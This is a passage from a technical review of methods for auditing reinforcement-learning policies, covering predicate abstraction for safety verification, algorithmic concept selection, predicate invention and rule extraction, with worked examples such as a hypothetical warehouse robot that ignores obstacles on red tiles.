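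The researchers get around this by adding a tree for each pair of values that violates the condition, such as x = 1 and y = 3. For that pair, the tree subtracts enough from the action's total that it can't be the highest, so Veritas never returns the pair as a solution.

They kept the Blocksworld and Transport tasks and added two new ones:

- Beluga is based on a logistics problem at Airbus. Transport planes deliver aircraft parts in one order, the factory requests them in another, and racks hold parts in the meantime. A state is unsafe if every rack is occupied.
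- Turtlebot is a small robot that measures distances to obstacles and can turn left, turn right or move forward. It starts k steps from the nearest obstacle and must never drive into one. The distances are real numbers, so there are infinitely many states.

In each task, the researchers trained tree ensembles to imitate a neural policy. Fidelity was close to 100% in almost all cases, though Beluga was sometimes difficult to learn. The ensembles were usually much faster to verify than the networks, often by orders of magnitude. Some took only seconds, while verification of the corresponding network had not finished after 12 hours. For a safe Turtlebot network, verification time didn't grow with k, because the network's safety depended on its behavior near the obstacle, however far away the robot started.

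Verifying the fast imitation instead of the network is risky, as one Turtlebot result shows. The second Turtlebot network was unsafe and drove into the wall, but the tree ensembles trained to imitate it turned away at the last step and were safe. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training encouraged the ensembles to differ from the network. They had chosen the ensembles with the highest fidelity on 10,000 sampled states. An audit that verified only these ensembles would have missed the collision, though Jain and colleagues compare the two as alternative policies and don't discuss audits.

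### Unsafe states with a probability

Many systems can't avoid all risk, so the question is how likely they are to reach an unsafe state. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to actions with random outcomes. The user sets an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, and the software tries to prove that the policy stays within that bound. The unsafe condition is the first predicate.

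A single path is no longer enough to show that a policy is unsafe, so the software collects paths until their probabilities add up to more than the bound. This creates a new kind of false alarm. Suppose the bound is 10% and the abstraction contains two unsafe paths with a probability of 6% each. Both may be real, but if they begin in different start states that share a cell, no single start state has a risk above 6%. The software again fixes this by adding a predicate, which separates the two start states. Vinzent and colleagues report that the method can derive non-trivial bounds on the risk, while existing probabilistic verification tools were ineffective on the same problems.

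### What the user still has to supply

Every new predicate compares state variables that are already in the model. In the corridor example, the procedure could find "floor is red" because the floor colour was one of the two variables. If the real robot detects the floor colour through a camera but the auditor's model has no variable for it, the procedure can't build that predicate. The auditor also couldn't connect the real network to the model, because the network's colour input would be missing. That is better than getting a misleading proof, but an auditor who trained a substitute network on the available variables would again be verifying an imitation.

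The networks in these studies have no memory. Weakest preconditions extend over several steps, but they describe only where the present state can lead and leave out how the agent reached it. To describe a robot that ignores obstacles for three seconds after crossing a red tile, someone would have to add a variable that counts the seconds since the crossing.

The unsafe condition limits what the check can detect at least as much as the predicates do. If it covers only collisions with people, a robot that drives into every shelf can still be proved safe. Some flaws aren't unsafe states. The Pong agents, for example, relied on the opponent's paddle to choose their actions, and no condition on the positions of the ball and paddles can express that reliance. If the unsafe condition were "the ball gets past the agent", the software could return a run in which the agent misses, but the auditor would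 still have to work out why.

A proof also holds only for the specified start condition and model. The Turtlebot model replaces the exact changes in the distance readings with a range of possible outcomes. Safety proofs remain valid under this approximation, but a collision found in the model might be impossible in reality.

### Whether the new predicates mean anything to a reader

A predicate such as d ≤ 1 is easy to read but harder to interpret, because most of the predicates have little to do with the policy. In the corridor, three of the four came from steps in which the environment ruled out the path, and only the floor colour came from a choice by the network. In the 8-puzzle run in the table, the network's choices caused the refinement in 12 of 66 rounds. An auditor looking for what the network depends on should therefore start with the predicates from those 12 rounds.

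Even these can mislead. In the corridor, s and w differed only in colour. Suppose the model also included the battery level, which was 40% in s and 85% in the w that the solver returned. The procedure would then add both "floor is red" and "battery ≥ 85%", and the predicates alone wouldn't show which one matters to the network. The 85% threshold would also be arbitrary, because a w with a different battery level would have given a different threshold.

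Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, tried to select the variables that matter. Starting from w, they let some variables take any value between their values in w and s, and held the others fixed. If the solver proves that the network's choice never changes, the variables that were allowed to vary are irrelevant there. The software tests the variables one by one this way, and also searches for the smallest change at which any variable becomes relevant. For the robot, the battery level could fall from 85% to 40% on a red floor without changing the decision to drive, so colour would be the only variable selected.

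The researchers were trying to speed up verification, but their results on speed were inconclusive. They compared seven ways of choosing predicates on 18 policies, with ten runs each. Their selection method was sometimes faster and sometimes slower than using every variable that differs. On nine of the 16 policies that at least one method could solve, even random choice took a time within an order of magnitude of the best method's.

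In one Blocksworld task with eight blocks, the selection method reduced the average number of predicates that came from the network's choices from 27 to 11. The total stayed at 62 because more predicates about the environment took their place. This suggests that quite different sets of predicates can support the same proof. The final list is thus a poor description of what the network uses, though Vinzent and colleagues don't draw this conclusion.

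The relevance test may be more useful to an auditor than the list. It resembles an intervention test run by a solver, and it covers every value in a range instead of the few a person would try. But the result can depend on the order in which the software tests the variables. If the robot drove at obstacles whenever the floor was red *or* the battery was above 80%, either condition alone would be enough to cause this in w. The software would mark whichever variable it tested first as irrelevant and the other as relevant.

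An auditor could also add the variables from these rounds to the vocabulary for program extraction. None of these papers tries this. It would work only for policies small enough to verify, or at least to take through a few rounds of refinement.

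## Concept sets chosen or invented by algorithm

Refinement by counterexample is practical only for small policies, but other methods let an algorithm supply much of the vocabulary for larger agents too. Some pick a few predicates from a long list, some build new ones from recordings of the agent, and some have a language model write them. If such a method worked well enough, it might no longer matter what an auditor forgot to list. These methods were developed mainly to produce readable agents that perform well, so the conclusions about audits below are inferences unless stated otherwise.

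### Decision-Relevant Selection

Raman and colleagues start with a bank of K concepts written by people or by a language model, and want an algorithm to pick the k concepts with which an agent can earn the most reward. Their bank for Pong has 228 concepts, and there are more than 10⁵⁴ ways to pick a quarter of them, too many to train an agent on each subset and compare. Their algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), instead checks which states a subset would put in the same cell and how much those states differ.

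The measure of difference is the *Q-distance*, the largest gap between the Q-values of two states for any one action:

D(s, s′) = max_a |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|.

Q(s, a) is again the total reward that follows action a in state s, but later rewards now count for less. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its size, where γ is a number below 1. The *abstraction error* ε of a vocabulary is the largest Q-distance between two states in the same cell. Let V* be the value of the best policy and V_c the value of the best policy that uses only the chosen concepts. Then, in every state,

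V*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)².

Raman and colleagues illustrate this with four states arranged in a ring and numbered 1 to 4. In each state the agent can move left, move right or stay. Every step it spends in state 1 or 3 earns one point, and states 2 and 4 earn nothing. The agent may use only one concept, either "the number is even" or "the number is divisible by 3". They report average rewards of 9.5 for the first and 9.1 for the second, which fit γ = 0.9 and a random starting state. With these settings, the Q-values of the best policy are:

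| State | Stay | Move left | Move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 2 or 4 | 8.1 | 9 | 9 |

The predicate "even" groups state 1 with 3 and state 2 with 4. The two states in each cell have identical Q-values, so ε = 0 and the agent loses nothing. It stays in odd states, worth 10 points, and leaves even ones, worth 9, for an average of 9.5.

"Divisible by 3" puts states 1, 2 and 4 in one cell. The Q-values for staying differ by 1.9 between states 1 and 2, so ε = 1.9. The agent must do the same thing in all three states, and its best option is to keep moving until it reaches state 3. It therefore leaves state 1, where it should have stayed. The four states are then worth 9.1, 9, 10 and 8.19 points, or 9.07 on average.

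In this example, the bound allows a loss of 2 × 1.9 / 0.01 = 380 points, although the real loss is at most 0.9 and no policy can earn more than 10. With γ = 0.9, the bound falls below 10 only if ε is below 0.05. (This calculation is not in the paper.) Raman and colleagues say that a tighter bound is hard to obtain. In practice, abstraction error is useful for comparing vocabularies but doesn't predict how much reward an agent will lose.

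### How the algorithm chooses

In practice, DRS works as follows.

1. Run a trained agent for 200,000 steps, record the states, and train a network to estimate their Q-values.
2. Merge all states that have the same value on every concept in the bank.
3. Calculate the Q-distance between every two of the remaining states.
4. Pick at most k concepts so that the Q-distances between states left in the same cell add up to as little as possible. The chosen concepts must also separate at least 75% of the pairs in which the agent takes different actions. If no set of concepts can do this, lower the requirement by five percentage points and try again.

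The selection took less than ten minutes in every environment. In Pong, the 200,000 steps contained only 1,951 different combinations of concept values.

In the original formulation, another constraint counts two states as separated only if the concepts also separate every pair with a larger Q-distance. Raman and colleagues prove that with this constraint, and without the 75% requirement, the algorithm finds the smallest possible abstraction error. They dropped the constraint in their experiments because it was too strict and reduced the reward in cart-pole. Their guarantee about the worst pair therefore doesn't cover the version they tested, which minimizes a sum.

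A variant called DRS-log selects concepts that a neural network will detect in images, and it accounts for the network's mistakes. If the network is right with probability δ, two states that differ in a concept still look different with probability δ² + (1 − δ)², because the network must be right about both or wrong about both. At 85% accuracy, this probability is about 75%.

### Results, and the comparison with hand-made sets

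The researchers tested DRS on cart-pole, Pong, Boxing, a grid world where the agent fetches a key to open a door, and a simulated diabetes patient who needs insulin doses. In each environment, the algorithm could pick a quarter of the concepts in the bank. They compared DRS with random selection, with picking the concepts that vary most, and with a greedy method that picks, one at a time, the concepts that best explain differences in Q-values.

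When the concept values were always correct, DRS beat the best of these alternatives by 159% in cart-pole, 44% for the diabetes patient, 28% in the grid world and 5% in Boxing, but it did poorly in Pong. With detectors that made mistakes, DRS and DRS-log were best or nearly best in all four environments tested, including Pong. In the grid world, DRS picked 11 of 44 concepts, including three of the four for the direction the agent is facing. The greedy and variation-based methods picked none of these, although an agent can hardly plan a route without knowing which way it is facing.

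According to the abstract, DRS also recovers concept sets that people had selected by hand. This test used photographs of birds and involved no agent. The dataset describes each bird with 312 attributes, of which researchers usually use a hand-picked 112. DRS picked the same 112, but so did the simple method that picks the concepts that vary most. The result is little evidence about the value of Q-distances, and it can't show whether DRS would find a concept that the experts had overlooked.

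### Applying DRS to the warehouse robot

Suppose an auditor uses DRS to choose a vocabulary for the robot that ignores obstacles on red tiles. If the bank has no concept for floor colour or anything that correlates with it, step 2 merges the collisions with the other obstacle states before the selection begins, and DRS does not report this. The auditor can still use the whole bank to look for within-cell disagreement before picking a readable subset. A very large bank is practical for this, since doubling the Pong bank to over 400 concepts increased the selection time by only 23%.

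Now suppose the bank includes "floor tile is red". DRS normally takes its Q-values from the best available policy, but floor colour makes no difference to the best robot. The auditor therefore has to use the audited robot's own actions and Q-values, which the definition of Q-distance permits. In this example, the penalty for a collision is 100 points and γ is 0.9. After stopping once in front of an obstacle, the robot will stay stopped if the tile is grey, but if the tile is red it will drive on at the next step and collide, for a discounted penalty of 90 points. The Q-distance between the two states is about 90.

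The flaw may still carry too little weight because it is rare. Suppose the auditor allows two concepts, and DRS has already picked "obstacle ahead". The other candidate is "battery is low", which is true in half of the 8,000 states without an obstacle and changes their value by 0.5 points. Leaving aside all other pairs, the choice looks like this:

| Second concept | Pairs it separates | Q-distance per pair | Reduction of the sum |
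|---|---|---|---|
| Floor tile is red | 20 × 1,980 = 39,600 | 90 | 3.6 million |
| Battery is low | 4,000 × 4,000 = 16 million | 0.5 | 8 million |

DRS would pick the battery. The 75% requirement doesn't prevent this, because "obstacle ahead" alone separates 99.75% of the pairs in which the robot acts differently.

This calculation counts every state in the log. If the software instead counts each distinct combination of concept values once, the flaw has much more weight. With a bank of "obstacle ahead", "floor tile is red" and "near loading bay", the log contains at most six combinations, since the only red tiles are near the bay. Eight pairs of these combinations have different actions, and two of those pairs involve the flaw.

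The auditor could also restore the constraint that Raman and colleagues dropped. The algorithm would then have to separate the pairs with a distance of 90 before those with a distance of 0.5, and would pick the floor colour. However, a single badly estimated Q-value can then determine the choice. Raman and colleagues prove that if all Q-values are accurate to within δ, the abstraction error of the chosen set is at most 4δ above the minimum. But a network trained on 10,000 states with 20 collisions may badly estimate the Q-values that determine the choice.

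### EXPIL: building predicates from recordings

DRS needs somebody to write the bank. In *EXPIL*, Sha, Shindo and colleagues (2024) instead describe a method that starts with only a few general relations and builds predicates from recordings of a trained agent. They tested it on three games. In Getout, the player collects a key and reaches a door while avoiding an enemy. In Loot, the player collects keys and opens the matching locks. In Threefish, a fish eats smaller fish and avoids bigger ones.

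1. The trained agent plays, and the software records 800 states for each action. A state lists which objects are present and their positions.
2. The software divides distance and direction into narrow intervals. For Getout there are 100 intervals of distance and 90 of direction. "The distance between enemy and player is from 0.04 to 0.05", measured as a fraction of the maximum, is one of over 800 candidate predicates.
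3. For each action, the software calculates the *necessity* of every candidate, which is the share of states with that action in which the candidate is true. It keeps the candidates with the highest scores.
4. It combines these predicates into rules for each action, adding one predicate at a time and keeping the best rules.
5. It joins intervals for the same two objects with "or" to make broader predicates. The *sufficiency* of a predicate is the share of states with *other* actions in which it is false. Starting with many intervals, the software removes those that lower the sufficiency most, until it reaches a chosen threshold.
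6. Each rule receives a weight, and the software adjusts the weights by playing the game.

Broadening a predicate tends to raise its necessity but lower its sufficiency. "The enemy is at some distance from the player" is true whenever the agent jumps, so its necessity is 1, but it is also true whenever the agent does anything else, so its sufficiency is 0. A predicate that limits the distance to a single narrow interval usually has high sufficiency but low necessity.

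For Getout, this process produced a predicate named InvP1, shown here in ordinary words together with a rule that uses it:

```
InvP1: the distance between enemy and player
       is from 0.04 to 0.08

jump if InvP1 is true
    and the key is gone
    and the enemy's direction is from 0 to 4 degrees
```

Nobody had told the software that this range of distances matters. The researchers interpret InvP1 as a safe distance for jumping.

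NUDGE is an earlier method that learns weights for rules, normally using predicates that people write for each game. Sha and colleagues withheld those predicates to make the comparison fair.

| Game | Random play | Human | Neural agent (PPO) | NUDGE | EXPIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getout | −22.5 | 13.5 | 3.8 | −26.1 | 13.7 |
| Loot | 0.6 | 5.7 | 4.5 | −0.2 | 4.3 |
| Threefish | −0.7 | 2.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 |

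EXPIL clearly beat NUDGE in all three games, beat the neural agent in two, and roughly equalled the human score in Getout. These are good results for an agent whose rules people can read, but step 6 adjusts those rules to earn more reward, so it can remove the mistakes an auditor is looking for. If the agent that supplied the recordings for Getout played about as well as the neural agent in the table, rules that score 13.7 can't be a faithful description of it. An auditor could skip step 6 and fit a decision tree to the agent's actions, using the invented predicates as its vocabulary.

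The necessity filter can also exclude the predicates needed to detect rare flaws. The warehouse robot drives in 8,020 states, and there is an obstacle ahead in 20 of them, so the predicate "obstacle ahead" has a necessity of 0.25% for the action "drive". In Getout, the researchers selected predicates with a necessity above 10%. At that threshold, no rule for driving could include "obstacle ahead". The recording step makes this worse, because a random sample of 800 driving states would contain about two collisions.

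### What people still supply to EXPIL

People still give EXPIL the list of objects, the relations "distance" and "direction", and a predicate for whether an object is absent, which Getout and Loot need because keys disappear. They also set the interval widths and the thresholds for necessity and sufficiency. The widths vary a lot between games. Loot uses eight intervals of direction and Threefish uses ten, and neither uses any of distance. None of these inputs covers colour, speed or past events. Sha and colleagues suggest adding other physical quantities, such as temperature, time and weight.

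Such general relations can still reveal something that nobody suspected, though only about listed objects. If EXPIL received both paddles and the ball in Pong, it could generate predicates for the direction from the agent's paddle to the opponent's without anyone asking for them. The paddles move only vertically, so this direction determines the vertical distance between them, which is the quantity that exposed the flaw in the Pong agents.

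### Policy graphs and thresholds cut from data

A *policy graph* summarizes an agent's behaviour as a network of cells. Each arrow shows an action and how often the agent moved from one cell to another by taking it. In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) generated such graphs automatically from an estimate of future reward and a set of recorded transitions. According to Saulières, a later method called CAPS forms the cells with a tree-based clustering algorithm and then describes each cell in a sentence.

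In many policy graphs, people write the predicates that define the cells. Alternatively, a decision tree can divide the states where the agent's actions change. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, warn that the resulting predicates may themselves need explaining, as with "sugar_high" and "sugar_low", which are separated by an arbitrary threshold the tree chose.

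In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) produce predicates of this type by fitting a small tree for each feature, which predicts the agent's action from that feature alone, and using the tree's splits as thresholds. A template turns these into sentences such as "speed is low AND distance is high", where "low" means only that the value is below the split. Because the method considers each feature separately, the split may not correspond to anything the agent does. If a robot brakes one metre from an obstacle when it is slow and three metres away when it is fast, a tree fitted to distance alone may split somewhere in between. Unlabelled features are even harder to interpret. In the human study in *ReShap*, participants answered questions about a decision tree using values such as "Feature 2 = 6909.615". A participant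 can follow the path through such a tree without knowing what the agent is reacting to.

Terra and colleagues also filter out infrequent combinations of predicate values. When a combination occurs with several actions, their extracted rules assign it the most typical one, and they try to reduce the number of such conflicts. This makes the explanation tidier, but the conflicts are within-cell disagreement, which an auditor needs to see. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) makes such cases more visible. Its algorithm looks for a short formula over given predicates that describes a set of demonstrations. If the formula earns too little reward compared with the original policy, the algorithm may drop the group of demonstrations that the predicates describe worst and try again. If every attempt fails, it treats the predicates as insufficient. An auditor could use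 both outcomes, and a dropped group is a good place to look for behaviour that depends on something the predicates don't cover.

Choosing the vocabulary that leaves the least uncertainty about the agent's actions is not a safe rule either. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe an agent at a traffic light that is yellow 50% of the time, red 45% and green 5%. Moving up earns a reward on green and a penalty on red. The agent always moves up on green and left on yellow, and on red it moves left, right or down at random. Suppose the vocabulary can have only one predicate.

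| Predicate | Remaining uncertainty about the action | What the graph shows |
|---|---|---|
| "Light is green" | 1.15 bits | up on green, otherwise usually left |
| "Light is red" | 0.95 bits | random on red, otherwise left 91% of the time |

(The figures in the table are calculated from the researchers' probabilities.) An algorithm that minimizes uncertainty would choose "light is red", but the graph would no longer show that the agent moves up only on green. An algorithm that selects for the highest possible fidelity would choose "light is green", at 70% compared with 65%. The researchers use a similar comparison to argue that such measures fail because they don't account for how much is at stake in a state.

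Their own remedy is to have people propose "desires", guesses about what the agent is trying to achieve, and check them against its behaviour. For agents in a cooperative cooking game, they proposed delivering soup, adding an onion to an empty pot and adding one to a pot already in use. In one kitchen layout, an agent was never in a position to do any of the three, so the researchers concluded that these desires couldn't explain its behaviour. They recommend proposing new ones in such cases. This check shows that the list has a gap, but people still have to guess what belongs there.

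### Predicates written by language models

A language model can write a long list of predicates in seconds, and Raman and colleagues name language models as one source of concept banks. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) had a language model write both the features and a complete policy for grid-world tasks. They gave the model documentation for a small programming language, a description of the task and sometimes a strategy for solving it. In one task, the agent had to unlock a door with a key, drop the key and pick up a box in the next room. The model's program for this task has eight rules. Under one of them, the agent goes to the door if it has the key and the door is closed.

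Every condition in those rules concerns something a player needs to know to solve the task. This is sensible for a program that plays, but many flaws depend on something the task doesn't require. A language model asked which features matter to a delivery robot would probably list obstacles, distances, the load and the battery, much as a person would, but it might leave out the colour of the floor.

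There seems to be no direct evidence on whether such lists repeat what people already expect, and Kadkol and Wong's study doesn't test it. They report giving the model a hint in ordinary language when a program made the agent walk in circles or skip necessary steps. For one version of their method, they also supplied some of the predicates. Human expectations can therefore enter through the task description, the hints, the supplied predicates and the model's training text. Researchers could test this by asking models to list features for Pong and counting how often they include the distance between the paddles, but recent models may have read about that flaw.

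It might help to show the language model what the agent does as well as what its task is. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that explanations from language models are prone to hallucination, and therefore bases them on a compact representation of the agent's behaviour around a given state. But when Terra and colleagues tried three language models for summarizing recordings, all three discarded part of the data. They therefore went back to a template for writing the explanations and used a language model only to turn users' questions into database queries. A summary could easily omit a detail such as twenty collisions among 10,000 states.

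### Naming a learned predicate

A learned predicate can capture a quantity that nobody thought to include in a hand-made vocabulary. Readers know what hand-made predicates mean, but a learned one is an interval, a formula or a direction in a network's internal representation, and a person has to work out what to call it.

An audit that relies on invented predicates can work well if they are built from simple parts. In *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an agent that stacks blocks learned rules using invented predicates labelled pred1 to pred4. The researchers worked out what the simplest predicates meant, then interpreted the ones built from them. They then noticed that the policy had no instruction for when all blocks are on the floor, so the agent had to move at random. Because the rules were the agent's actual policy, the researchers didn't have to check the flaw on a separate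 network.

An algorithm can suggest names too, but only from a list. *Explain via Any Concept* (Tan, Zhou and Chen, 2024) explains an image classifier by approximating its final layer with a weighted sum of concepts supplied by a user. The residual is the part the sum fails to reproduce, and a large one means that the user's concepts leave out something the classifier relies on. To name the missing part, the software searches a large list of words, which can come from a database or a language model, and adds the concept closest to the residual, repeating until the residual is small. If the right concept isn't on the list, the software still returns the nearest one available, which may be a proxy. Tan, Zhou and Chen note that an unlimited number of combinations could reproduce the residual, so a good fit doesn't prove that the names are right.

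Interpreting InvP1 as a safe jumping distance also goes beyond the evidence. EXPIL's scores show that the agent often jumps when the enemy is in this range and seldom does anything else there, but not that those jumps are safe. An agent that regularly jumped too late could produce a similar predicate, and a reader who expected competent play might give it the same name. To check whether the jumps are safe, an auditor would have to count how often the enemy catches the player after one. Two of the four published rules for jumping also require the door to be in a particular direction. This may be part of the agent's strategy, or the door may have been there in many of the recorded jumps by coincidence.

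The auditor can check a name by creating situations in which the name and an alternative explanation predict different behaviour. Suppose an algorithm finds a feature in the warehouse robot's network that is active before every collision, and the auditor names it "red floor tile". If the feature also activates for a red box on a grey floor, the name is too narrow. If it stays inactive on a red tile in a dim corridor, it may depend on brightness as well as colour. The auditor also has to check whether the robot drives at obstacles in these cases, because a feature can be active before every collision without causing any of them.

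## Two 2026 studies of agents described in a fixed set of features

Two papers from September 2026 provide some evidence of how much an audit's findings depend on the auditor's vocabulary. *Auditability Is Not One Property* describes a whole population of agents in one fixed vocabulary. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, describes the same recorded behaviour with one feature set after another. Itkin wants to simulate groups of agents with little compute and doesn't discuss audits, so the study's implications for auditors are inferences.

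### Rules over a fixed set of bins

The first study trained eight networks on cart-pole and eight on Acrobot, a task in which a two-part pendulum has to swing its free end above a line. Within each task, the networks differed only in their random seed. Before training, the author ran a random policy and divided the range of each state variable into four bins, each holding a quarter of the recorded values. Cart-pole has four state variables, which gives 4⁴ = 256 cells, and Acrobot has six, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096. The bins stayed the same for every agent.

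1. Log every state and action during training, and replace each state with its cell.
2. In each cell, find the action the agent took most often. "In this cell, take this action" is a candidate rule. Its *confidence* is the share of visits to the cell in which the agent took that action.
3. Keep the rule if the agent took the action there at least eight times and the confidence is at least 70%.
4. Combine the eight agents' rules into one policy, which follows the matching rule with the highest confidence. If no agent has a rule for the cell, average the outputs of the eight networks and take the action with the highest average.

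A *blind spot* is a state for which step 4 finds no rule, even though the agents receive it and act in it as they do in any other.

The paper treats auditability as six properties and tests each separately.

| Property | What the test measures | Cart-pole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | whether replaying the logged actions reproduces the log | passed | passed |
| Lossless coding | whether decompressing the log restores it exactly | passed | passed |
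| Rule coverage | share of the combined policy's steps with a matching rule | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| Behavioural agreement | share of new states in which two agents act alike | 51.4% | – |
| Composition quality | score of the combined policy | 206 (best possible: 500) | −443 (worst possible: −500) |
| Value-model reliability | whether estimates of future reward are good enough to choose actions | failed | failed |

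For cart-pole, the paper also reports something close to fidelity, which isn't among the six. On average, an agent's own rules covered 47.7% of its steps in new games, and on those steps they matched the network's action 88.7% of the time. The combined policy has much higher coverage because it draws on eight sets of rules. Its coverage is also measured only on the states it visits itself.

Coverage can rise while fidelity falls. In a separate experiment, the author forced cart-pole agents to follow their own rules during training. Average coverage rose from 47.7% to 76.1%, but the rules' agreement with the network fell from 88.7% to 67.6%. Logged actions that the rules had determined made up 68% of the evidence for the final rules. The procedure never withdrew a rule, because an agent that has to follow a rule can't produce evidence against it.

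### Shared rules and different behaviour

The main comparison is between two cart-pole agents, with random seeds 11 and 29. For 77 cells, both agents have a rule, and the two rules give the same action in all of them. The overlap between the rule sets (the number of rules in both sets divided by the number in either) is 0.58. The author then compared the two networks' actions in 5,000 new states from each agent's games. The actions matched in 51.4% of the states. Always guessing the more common action of the agent whose game the state came from would have been right in 51.3%.

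One of these agents keeps the pole up for the full 500 steps, while the other drops it after about 131. An auditor who compared the agents' rules cell by cell would have found no contradiction between the two sets.

The detailed results are more extreme than the average. Each agent almost always pushed the cart in one direction in states from the other's games. In the states from the failing agent's games, the working agent pushed the same way 4,994 times out of 5,000, while the failing agent pushed about equally often in each direction. In the states from the working agent's games, the failing agent pushed the other way all 5,000 times.

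The study has no clear example of the reverse, agents that behave alike but have different rules. The closest is Acrobot, where all eight agents scored −500 when they always took their preferred action, yet only two cells had a rule in all eight sets, and the rules conflicted in both. But the paper doesn't report how often the Acrobot agents act alike, and agents can get the same low score by acting differently.

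The paper suggests that one explanation for the cart-pole result is that the bins are too coarse. Two agents might share a rule for a cell but disagree on nearly every state in it. However, the confidence threshold limits this disagreement. If each agent takes the same action in at least 70% of a cell's states, both must take it in at least 40% of them. (This calculation is not in the paper.) Agreement could fall below 40% only if the agents' percentages were measured over different sets of states, or if the networks now act differently than they did in the log.

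Both are possible here. The agents visited different states, and the rules come from the whole of training, when the agents were still learning and chose actions partly at random. The comparison used the finished networks, which always took their preferred action. Many of the 10,000 states may also have been in cells where one or both agents had no rule, and overlap between rules gives no information about those cells.

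### Results that depend on the threshold, the bins or the log

In an earlier version, the author required a confidence of 90%. So few rules passed that the combined policy had no matching rule in any of its decisions in new games, which amounts to 100% blind spots. The networks made every decision, and the paper calls the result "the fallback in disguise". (At the same threshold, a pilot with two agents found rules for 0.41% and 6.98% of steps, which is very little but more than none. The paper doesn't reconcile these figures.)

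The problem would not have shown up in the score. On cart-pole, the averaged networks reach the maximum of 500 by themselves, while the policy that mostly follows rules scores 206. Because the final version falls back on the averaged networks, it would score well even if none of its rules were usable.

The threshold alone doesn't explain why so few rules passed. A rule can have low confidence because its cell mixes states the agent treats differently, because the agent was trying out random actions, or because the agent's policy changed during training. Only the first is a fault of the vocabulary, and the confidence score doesn't distinguish it from the other two.

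For the warehouse robot that ignores obstacles on red tiles, the rule "stop at obstacles" has a confidence of 99%. At a threshold of 70%, the auditor would get this rule, and the only sign of the 20 collisions would be that its confidence is one percentage point short of 100%. At a threshold of 99.5%, the rule would be dropped and every obstacle would become a blind spot. The second result is more useful, even though it looks worse, because it directs the auditor to the states where the vocabulary fails.

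When two cart-pole agents both had a rule for a cell, the rules had the same action 99.9% of the time on average. The paper attributes this to the four-way bins, which describe the state so roughly that the most common action hardly varies between agents. The bins seem to be the main reason, but the threshold probably contributes too, because it removes the cells in which an agent often used both actions, where two agents' most common actions are likeliest to differ.

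The author measured the 51.4% agreement in behaviour by comparing the networks' actions directly, so it does not depend on the bins or the threshold. These affect only how similar the rules look.

In Acrobot, the choice of log mattered more than either. The combined policy scored −443 with rules made from the actions taken in training. When the author relabelled the same recorded states with the action that each finished network prefers, much as VIPER does, the score rose to −142. Coverage barely changed, from 95.7% to 95.4%. An auditor using the first set of rules might have blamed the vocabulary for a fault in the labels.

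The study used only two thresholds and only four bins per number, so how much the bins matter remains unknown. The author has published the logs, so somebody could repeat the extraction with eight or sixteen bins to see whether the two cart-pole agents' rules begin to conflict.

### Opinion formulas with more and more features

Itkin varies the vocabulary in this way, but for a different kind of agent. The data come from *Physics of Agents* (2026), which models opinions in groups of language-model agents with equations adapted from the physics of magnets. Each group has 32 agents, and in each of eight rounds they report whether they agree with a statement. Positive and negative links between agents represent good and bad relationships. Itkin used 9,455 of the 9,600 recorded runs, excluding those with missing or inconsistent opinions.

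Itkin fits a formula that predicts each agent's next opinion. An earlier preprint, *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), had proposed replacing language-model agents with small formulas like this so that a laptop can simulate large groups. Such a formula is a readable program, and its features are its vocabulary. Write sᵢ(t) for the opinion of agent i in round t, which is +1 for "agree" and −1 for "disagree". With N agents, the features that describe the others are:

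- m(t) = (1/N) Σⱼ sⱼ(t), the average opinion of the whole group
- dᵢ⁺ and dᵢ⁻, the numbers of neighbours with a positive and a negative link to agent i
- hᵢ⁺(t) and hᵢ⁻(t), the sums of those neighbours' opinions

If an agent has positive links to three others, of whom two agree and one disagrees, then dᵢ⁺ = 3 and hᵢ⁺ = 1. With zᵢ(t) for the list of features, the formula is

probability that agent i agrees in round t + 1 = σ(b + θ·zᵢ(t)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

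The fitting procedure chooses the number b and the weights θ.

Itkin scores each formula in two ways. The first is *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the opinion the agent adopted, averaged over agents and rounds. The second is the group error. To measure it, Itkin gives the formula only the starting opinions, has it generate all later ones 200 times, and compares the resulting average opinion in each round with the recorded average. Since the average lies between −1 and 1, this error can be at most 2.

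The table shows how much each addition improved the two scores on 18 questions not used in the fitting, with 95% intervals in brackets. The figures for neighbour counts are differences between two published comparisons.

| Feature set | Number of features | Reduction in log loss | Reduction in group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction: own current opinion, own first opinion, round number | 3 | – | – |
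| + average opinion of the group | 4 | – | – |
| + neighbour counts | 6 | 0.0003 | −0.0003 |
| + neighbours' opinions | 8 | 0.1515 (0.136 to 0.168) | 0.0318 (0.019 to 0.048) |
| + two past rounds | 14 | 0.0116 (0.009 to 0.015) | −0.0005 (−0.007 to 0.005) |

(Itkin's pooled comparisons start from the group average, so there is no figure for adding it.)

Neighbours' opinions matter most. A formula that uses them had lower log loss than one that uses only the group average in all 16 combinations of language model, question type and test setting. For GPT-4o-mini on questions with a correct answer, log loss fell from 0.567 to 0.215, which means the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the agent's actual choice rose from 57% to 81%.

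From a single fidelity score for the largest formula, an auditor could not tell how much the neighbours' opinions contribute, or that the neighbour counts are nearly useless. Comparing several feature sets on the same test data also gives the auditor a reference point. As with the loading bay, though, a higher score after adding a feature doesn't prove that the agent uses that feature.

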